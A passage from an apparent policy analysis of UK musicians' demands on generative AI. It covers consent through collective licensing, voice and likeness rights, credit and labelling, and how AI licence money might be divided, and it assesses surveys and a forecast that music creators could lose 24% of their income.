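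Under collective licensing, musicians authorise a society to license their work, an AI company takes one licence from the society, and the society shares out the money. This makes it much easier to ask for consent, because each musician's one decision covers every AI company that uses the scheme. It respects opt-in consent if joining the AI scheme is a separate choice from joining the society. The consent is less specific than the signatories of the June letter want. A songwriter might accept a tool that helps people practise the guitar and refuse one that produces finished songs, but she could not make that choice unless the society offered separate licences.

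A collecting society also can't license a right that its member has already given to a label. Gervais (2024), a legal scholar at Vanderbilt University, examined a possible solution in a white paper for a songwriters' campaign. The law would give the original human creator a new right, which the creator could assign to a society. But Gervais analysed it as a right of remuneration, which guarantees payment but doesn't necessarily include the power to refuse. It would therefore meet the union's demand for pay more fully than its demand for consent.

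Some European collecting societies want extended collective licensing, according to a summary of their views by the Council of the EU. Under this system a society can license the work of people who never joined it, usually unless they opt out. That would solve the problem of the missing guitarist, but by treating his silence as consent, which the CMM ruled out in 2025. Campaigners who accept it would have to explain why they object to the government's proposed opt-out but not to one run by a collecting society. They could answer that the society would at least charge for the use and might hold the guitarist's share until he appeared. This is an advantage over the government's abandoned exception, but some participants in the London roundtable said collecting societies could be slow or ineffective at paying people.

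Ordinary collective licensing therefore looks compatible with individual consent, as long as members choose it specifically for AI. But it doesn't settle disputes between co-writers unless they have agreed beforehand to accept the society's decision. Extended collective licensing covers more music because it requires permission from fewer people.

### Voice, likeness and digital replicas

A singer's voice needs separate consent because a licence for her recordings doesn't cover everything an AI company might do with her voice. A developer could build a voice model from hours of her radio interviews, which her label doesn't own, and use it to generate a song she never sang. That song might not copy any recording. The Trichordist makes the point about American law, under which a performer may have a right of publicity, which lets her control commercial use of her identity. A label doesn't acquire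 that right just by owning her recordings.

WSTW explained that a singer who leaves her label and wants to clone her own voice may have to avoid training the clone on recordings that the label owns exclusively. She controls her identity and the label controls the recordings, so a clone made from those recordings needs permission from both.

UK law is less clear than American law about the use of a person's identity. At the London roundtable, some participants wanted a new personality right against digital replicas, while others thought copyright and performers' rights might already provide a remedy. Performers' rights control the copying of a recorded performance, so they may not cover a new performance that only sounds like the singer. Moral rights don't fully solve the problem either, because they protect a person's work rather than the person.

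The Council Of Music Makers (CMM) wants the UK government to strengthen personality rights at home and work with other countries on them. In 2025 it named voice and likeness among the things that new laws should protect. Its short statements don't define likeness or specify how long protection should last after a person's death. One possible model is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which, according to Campos Valverde and Kaye, strengthened rights over name, image and likeness and made it a crime to clone an artist's voice with AI without the artist's consent. A UK government working group has begun looking at personality rights, among other measures, and the MPA, the music publishers' trade body, announced in its *Policy Download* (2025) that it would take part.

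The definition of likeness could divide the CMM's members. A law against AI imitations that listeners would mistake for a particular person would help famous singers, many of whom the FAC represents, but would do little for session guitarists unknown to the public. The Trichordist includes phrasing and instrumental technique among the recognisable traits that AI can imitate, and protecting those might help session guitarists. But guitarists learn by copying each other, so a right over technique could threaten human players unless Parliament limited it to AI imitations.

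Contracts could also weaken any new right. The campaigners behind the June letter told Music Week that artists signing new deals had to surrender their moral, image and personality rights without negotiation. If UK law created a personality right that artists could assign in full, labels would probably make its assignment a standard term. A complete ban on transfers would go too far, because a singer may want to sell a game studio the use of her voice. Parliament could let artists license a named use for a fixed period and make any broader surrender ineffective.

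Campos Valverde and Kaye warn that even when an artist consents to an AI lookalike, it may harm new artists, who would have to compete with it.

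## Credit and pay, and what surveys of musicians show

Campaigners often ask for credit, labelling and pay together, but an AI company could provide any one without the others. Crediting means naming the people whose work went into a piece of music, while labelling means disclosing that a machine generated it. A track could be labelled "AI-generated" even if nobody whose music trained the model had been paid.

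### Credit and the difficulty of tracing

Credit is the least developed of the three demands. In its five fundamentals, the Council Of Music Makers asks for labelling, a fair share of income and records of training, but it doesn't ask AI companies to name contributors on each output. Naomi Pohl of the Musicians' Union comes closer to asking for this in *Naomi Pohl*, an interview published by the National Music Council. She wants companies to keep the metadata in music files intact, including the names of writers and players, so that creators get credit and payment. The Ivors Academy has mostly asked for transparency about AI music, which would help with credit but wouldn't guarantee it.

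The TUC's manifesto *AI for creative workers*, which covers many trades besides music, has the most detailed proposals. The TUC wants technology companies to credit workers consistently when using their work. It also wants to ban contracts that waive the moral right to a credit, and to end the rule that people must formally assert this right before they can rely on it.

The music business already has some of the necessary systems. DDEX, a standards body for music data, has a format for recording who took part in a studio session and sending their names with the track, according to Venable (2026). A developer that received this data could publish a list of everyone whose work it had used, even without knowing what the model learned from each person.

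It is difficult to identify the musicians whose work influenced a particular output. In principle, a developer could measure a song's influence by retraining the model without it and comparing the two models' responses to the same prompt. Doing this for millions of songs would be too expensive, so researchers use approximations. Even a perfect measurement might not help much. If a model learned the same guitar pattern from a thousand blues recordings, removing one would barely change the output, because the other 999 would remain. Each guitarist's measured influence would be close to zero, although the model couldn't have learned the pattern without them as a group.

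A less demanding method is to search a catalogue for songs that resemble the output. But two songs can sound alike because both borrow from a third, and the closest match may not have been in the training data. Participants in the University College London roundtable that Wolters Kluwer summarised said current technical frameworks for tracking the use of works were underdeveloped and largely ineffective. They were more hopeful about a new kind of watermark, an inaudible mark in a file that can survive most edits. It could help show which files a developer had copied, but not which of them shaped a given output.

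Tracing is easy when the user starts from a known song. Udio's licensed service will probably let people remix existing tracks or swap in a cloned voice, according to Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026). The company can log which track and voice the user picked, so detailed credit is realistic for remixes. For music generated from a text prompt, a list of training works is about the best anyone can currently offer.

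### Labelling

Both bodies want clear labels on AI-generated music, and the TUC adds that software as well as people should be able to read them. Listeners need these labels, as few could recognise AI music in a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries by the streaming service Deezer. Rantakallio, Ojanen and Ylivuori (2026) report this finding in *Inhimillisen työn arvo ja tekoäly musiikissa ja tieteellisessä julkaisemisessa*, a Finnish journal editorial, and add that people were uploading 50,000 fully AI-made tracks to Deezer every day.

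A company that generates music can add a label when it creates the file, but someone who hopes to pass the track off as their own has a reason to remove the label. Streaming services would therefore also need software that detects AI music. Such software makes mistakes, and a false accusation could cost a human musician income.

It is also unclear how much AI a track must contain to need a label. The CMM's demand covers "AI-generated works" but sets no threshold. Water & Music and Moises' *Tools, not tricks* (2026), a survey of 1,525 musicians, found that 71% used AI to separate a recording into its individual parts, while 24% used it to generate full songs. A label covering both uses would tell listeners very little. A sensible threshold might require labels for tracks in which AI produced the vocals, the tune or a main instrumental part, but not for those in which it only cleaned up the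 sound.

*Crafting Responsive Assessments of AI and Tech-Impacted Futures*, the CREAATIF project's report on creative freelancers, also recommends "human made" marks. Musicians might be able to charge more for work with these marks, but they would have to prove that they made it.

### What "fair" pay would cover

The Council of Music Makers (CMM) has never said what percentage would be fair. In November 2025 it asked for a share of all AI income, "including lump sum payments, equity and legal settlements", which are the kinds of income a label could most easily keep.

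A lump sum might cover a million recordings without pricing any of them individually. Some participants at the London roundtable doubted that this money would reach artists. They pointed out that many contracts promise payment only for "direct and identifiable" uses, which they thought would exclude training.

If a label accepts shares in an AI company in place of some of its licence fee, an artist paid a percentage of the fee gets less, and the label keeps any profit when it sells the shares. Settlements raise a similar problem because the label sues as the copyright owner, even though the AI company copied other people's songs and performances. Complete Music Update (2025) reported that after Universal settled with Udio, campaigners asked whether Udio had paid any money and how Universal would distribute it.

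Both bodies also want the terms of AI deals disclosed. The open letter of June 2026, *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals Without Meaningful Consent*, asks for clarity about the percentages going to the creator, the label and the AI company. Without those figures, musicians can't tell how much they would receive from a promise to share revenue. In September 2026 Warner Music's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that its "artists and songwriters will share in revenue" from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). This is a commitment to pay them, but the quoted promise gives no percentage and doesn't mention session musicians.

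Payment doesn't have to depend on tracing. The TUC's manifesto compares several schemes, including a levy on AI companies' revenue and a fund like the Public Lending Right, which pays authors when libraries lend their books. Both could pay people whose work nobody can trace, though neither would let them refuse the use of their work. The TUC wants one scheme to compensate people for past use and another to pay those who agree to future use. A levy makes the most sense for past use because it's too late to ask for consent.

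### Songs against recordings

The Academy worries that songwriters will get too little even if labels and publishers share the money fairly with their own artists and writers. Roberto Neri complained in 2024 that labels usually negotiate with digital services first, "leaving publishers to compete for a smaller share" (MusicRadar, *If industry solutions fall short, we are prepared to call for legislative action*, 2024). He was talking about streaming, but AI deals could follow the same pattern, because an AI company has a limited budget for music and whatever it promises the labels is no longer available for songwriters and their publishers.

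The timing of AI deals in the United States gives some support to this worry. The Next Web's *From AI deals to streaming fraud, the music industry is wrestling with* (2026) reports that the National Music Publishers' Association announced deals with Udio and another AI company, Klay, in June 2026, more than seven months after Universal's deal with Udio, and called them the first industry-wide AI licences for publishers. The later date doesn't prove that songwriters got less, because that depends on the terms.

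IMPF (2025), an international body for independent music publishers, urged its members to reject any AI licence that gives songwriters and publishers less than 50% of the proceeds. It argued that AI companies value the underlying composition, "not the master recording". This is true of a lyrics generator, which may never use a recording. The argument is much less convincing for software that generates finished audio, which also has to learn what voices, instruments and studio production sound like. An equal split is a reasonable opening position for such software, but IMPF's argument doesn't show that songwriters and publishers should get half.

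The Academy also wants songwriters to get "points", a percentage of the income from the recording. Neri said "we're still fighting for that" in Music Week's *It's on the labels to deliver*. Points would protect songwriters from a poor split, since they would earn from both the song and the recording.

### The single session fee

The Musicians' Union worries instead that session players will get nothing. Unlike radio play, streaming brings them no royalty on top of their one-off fee. Far Out's *How much do session musicians earn from streaming?* cites a musician who received £40 for playing on Amy Winehouse's "Back to Black" in 2006.

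The union's agreement with the BPI raised the standard fee for a pop session from £130 to £182, and a classical violinist's from £92.96 to £106.90, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The UK government just unveiled a new label-led initiative to improve pay*. Pohl welcomed the rise but said in Music Week's *A sustainable music ecosystem that truly supports creators* that it "doesn't address a lack of royalties for session musicians". Musicians who played on older recordings, which make up much of what an AI company would license, also get nothing from higher fees for new sessions.

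The union had earlier turned down a pay offer because it also wanted streaming royalties. The BPI's Sophie Jones called its demands "neither viable nor reasonable" and said that royalties for session players would ultimately affect featured artists and songwriters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why has the Musicians' Union in the UK declined a pay rise*. She has a point if labels' share of the money is fixed. The union would presumably answer that labels should pay the royalties out of their own share.

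The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) is suing Universal and Warner over whether a 1999 clause in their collective agreement covers AI training. The clause requires labels to pay players when they put a recording to a "new use". The payment is the rate in the relevant union agreement, as if the musician had returned to the studio to record for that purpose. Universal and Warner say they owe nothing because no union agreement sets a rate for AI training. The AFM calls this reading "nonsensical", according to Complete Music Update's *AFM insists 'new use' clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026). It also argues that people may stream AI outputs or use them in videos, which existing agreements do cover. The union seems to have the better argument about the clause's purpose, since a promise to pay for unforeseen uses would achieve little if it applied only where a rate already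 existed. But the labels' reading may fit the payment formula better. The Musicians' Union could avoid this problem by including a default rate in any AI term it negotiates.

### Dividing £100

In an example with invented figures, an AI company pays £100 to license one track, which has two writers, a singer and a session guitarist. Under both rules in this example, the publisher keeps a quarter of the song's money and passes the rest to the writers.

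Under the first rule, the recording gets £80 and the song £20. The label pays the singer a 20% royalty under her contract, and the guitarist has already been paid his fee. Under the second rule, the song gets half, as IMPF wants. The other half goes to the recording and is split the way PPL divides radio money, with half for the label and the rest shared 65:35 between the singer and the guitarist.

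| | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two writers together | £15.00 | £37.50 |
| Publisher | £5.00 | £12.50 |
| Singer | £16.00 | £16.25 |
| Session guitarist | £0.00 | £8.75 |
| Label | £64.00 | £25.00 |

The writers and the guitarist earn much more under the second rule, and the label loses most of its income. The singer gains only 25p. If her contract paid a 25% royalty instead of 20%, she would get £20 under the first rule and lose money by switching. But a label can normally set her royalties against an advance she hasn't yet earned back, so she might receive none of the £16 due under the first rule. PPL pays performers directly, so a scheme modelled on it would avoid that.

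The second rule makes two changes that help different people. If the song's share rose to £50 but the singer stayed on her 20% contract, she would get £10, £6 less than before. If performers got half of the recording's money but the song's share stayed at £20, the singer would get £26 and the guitarist £14, while the writers would still get £15. The Academy's members would gain more from the first change, and the union's performers from the second. The CMM can avoid this conflict only as long as it doesn't specify what shares would be "fair".

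Real payments per track could also be tiny. If an AI company paid £10 million for five million tracks, each track would earn £2, and the guitarist's share under the second rule would be 17.5p. He would need to have played on about a thousand of them to earn as much as he would from one pop session.

### Surveys of the two bodies' own members

In late 2025 the Finnish Musicians' Union and the UK Musicians' Union invited their professional performers to fill in a short online survey about how AI was affecting their work. The survey did not ask for contact details. It was part of a larger study of media, arts and entertainment workers, which the European Commission helped fund. The Belgian consultancy TWIIID wrote the study, which has a separate volume for the International Federation of Musicians.

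The wider study surveyed both unions as organisations and individual workers in a few hand-picked unions. These results need to stay separate because a union official's opinion is not a substitute for a member's experience. Results from different professions need to stay separate too. In the European Federation of Journalists' *Study on AI and work in the media sector* (2026), journalists' greatest concern was deepfakes and misinformation, at 93.5%, which is weak evidence of what worries a session violinist. The study's introduction describes its findings as perceptions at the end of 2025 and offers them as a basis for collective bargaining. Any figure that pools British and Finnish musicians would also be a poor estimate for the Musicians' Union alone.

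The Academy doesn't appear to have published a survey of its members on AI. It did survey composers about commissions in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. According to Planet Hugill (2022), 44% said commissions had become less frequent since the start of their careers, and 46% said fees per minute of music had fallen or stayed the same. These results are a useful baseline because they show that many composers already thought their work was declining, so a fall in a composer's commissions by 2026 would not necessarily be due to AI.

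### Surveys of overlapping groups

CREAATIF worked with four unions, including the Musicians' Union, and reached 335 freelancers through workshops and surveys. These included actors, writers, translators and technicians, so campaigners would be wrong to cite it as a survey of 335 musicians. Its executive summary describes "major changes to the quantity and quality of their work" and contracts that give companies unlimited rights to use people's voices for AI training. The findings are good evidence of the kinds of harm freelancers face, but not of how common each one is.

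The project also produced a chart for musicians, *The Musicians Union*, which lists risks and benefits by type of work. Session players may lose jobs to automated orchestral software, and freelance orchestral players may lose library sessions, in which they record stock music for films and adverts. Home recording artists get better mixing tools, and songwriters can develop an idea from a hummed tune. A tool that saves a composer the cost of an orchestra takes work from the players, so the same software may affect the Academy's members and the union's very differently.

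PRS for Music, the collecting society for songwriters, composers and publishers, has the largest of the British samples here. Many Academy members belong to it. More than 2,630 PRS members answered its latest survey, which Moore (2026), in *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*, compared with one from 2023:

- 79% worried about competition from AI-generated music, up five percentage points.
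- 76% agreed that AI could harm creators' livelihoods.
- 93% said creators deserve payment if their music is used for AI-generated content.
- 92% wanted AI tools to be transparent about how they generate music.
- More than 90% wanted to decide whether their music can train AI tools.

In a separate study by the Independent Society of Musicians, 73% of musicians said unregulated generative AI threatened their ability to earn a living, according to Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026). Both organisations published their results while lobbying ministers on copyright.

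The main weakness of surveys like these is self-selection, since people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. Suppose a society has 100,000 members and half of them worry about AI. If 4% of the worried members respond but only 1% of the others do, the society gets 2,500 responses, 80% from worried members. A larger sample wouldn't correct this. GEMA and SACEM's *AI and Music*, a study for the German and French collecting societies, had more than 15,000 respondents, and its foreword treats the high turnout as a sign of how concerned people are. If that's right, unconcerned members were less likely to reply.

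*Tools, not tricks* found that 78% of professionals use AI, but self-selection may make that figure too high for musicians in general. Moises, which commissioned the survey, sells AI tools to musicians, and about 80% of respondents came through one recruitment channel.

Some of the PRS results are more reliable than others. Self-selection alone could turn an even split into 93% support for payment only if supporters were about 13 times as likely to respond as everyone else, which is hard to believe. It could more easily have inflated the share who worry about competition (79%). The five-point rise since 2023 is less reliable still, because different people may have answered each time.

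The PRS survey also can't show which demand matters most, because members could agree with all of them. Participants at the London roundtable said that creators tend to care less about whether AI companies train on their work than about payment and attribution. That could be true even if more than 90% want a choice about training. A survey could measure how strongly they want that choice by asking whether they would turn down a specific sum to keep their music out of AI training.

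### The projected loss of 24%

In a statement published by Record of the Day, Neri said that songwriters and media composers "face losing nearly a quarter of their income by 2028" because of generative AI. The figure matches the 24% loss for music creators projected by CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies. It is a forecast, not a measurement of income the Academy's members have already lost.

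CISAC forecast that AI-generated music would be worth €16 billion in 2028 and make up about 20% of streaming revenue, according to Prospect. The forecast assumes that regulation stays as it was. MusicRadar's *By 2028, AI music is projected to account for 20 percent* explained that CISAC expected creators to lose out because AI companies would use their work without paying and AI music would replace some of their existing income.

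The two kinds of loss need different remedies. A law requiring consent and payment could get creators the licence fees they have not been paid. But licensed AI music can still take listeners away from human musicians. Licensing would protect musicians from the effects of that loss only if it made AI music scarcer or more expensive, or if the fees were large enough to make up for it.

Similar figures from other organisations can make the forecast look better supported than it is. A UNESCO report in February 2026 also gave a possible fall of 24%, according to UN News (2026), but this appears to repeat CISAC's number. AlphaGalileo's *Threat or opportunity?* quotes a separate estimate that 27% of music creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. It also assumes unregulated and unlicensed AI, so it doesn't test the forecast's most important assumption.

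Early data show no collapse in creators' income. CISAC (2025) reported that royalties collected for creators rose 6.6% in 2024 to a record €13.97 billion, with digital income up 11.2%. This total is only a partial measure of musicians' income, because it includes film, literature and visual art and leaves out income that doesn't pass through collecting societies, such as a composer's commission fees. AI music was also much less common in 2024 than it is now. Creative Industries News (2026) reported that global recorded music revenue rose 6.4% in 2025, but that figure measures the industry's sales, not what musicians earned.

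Growth in total income could also hide a loss. If a songwriter earns £100 today and would earn £120 in 2028 without AI, losing 24% of the £120 would leave her with £91.20, less than 9% below her current income. To test the projection, researchers would need to compare what creators earn in 2028 with a credible estimate of what they would have earned without AI. They would also have to allow for the licensing deals that labels and publishers have signed since CISAC made its forecast.
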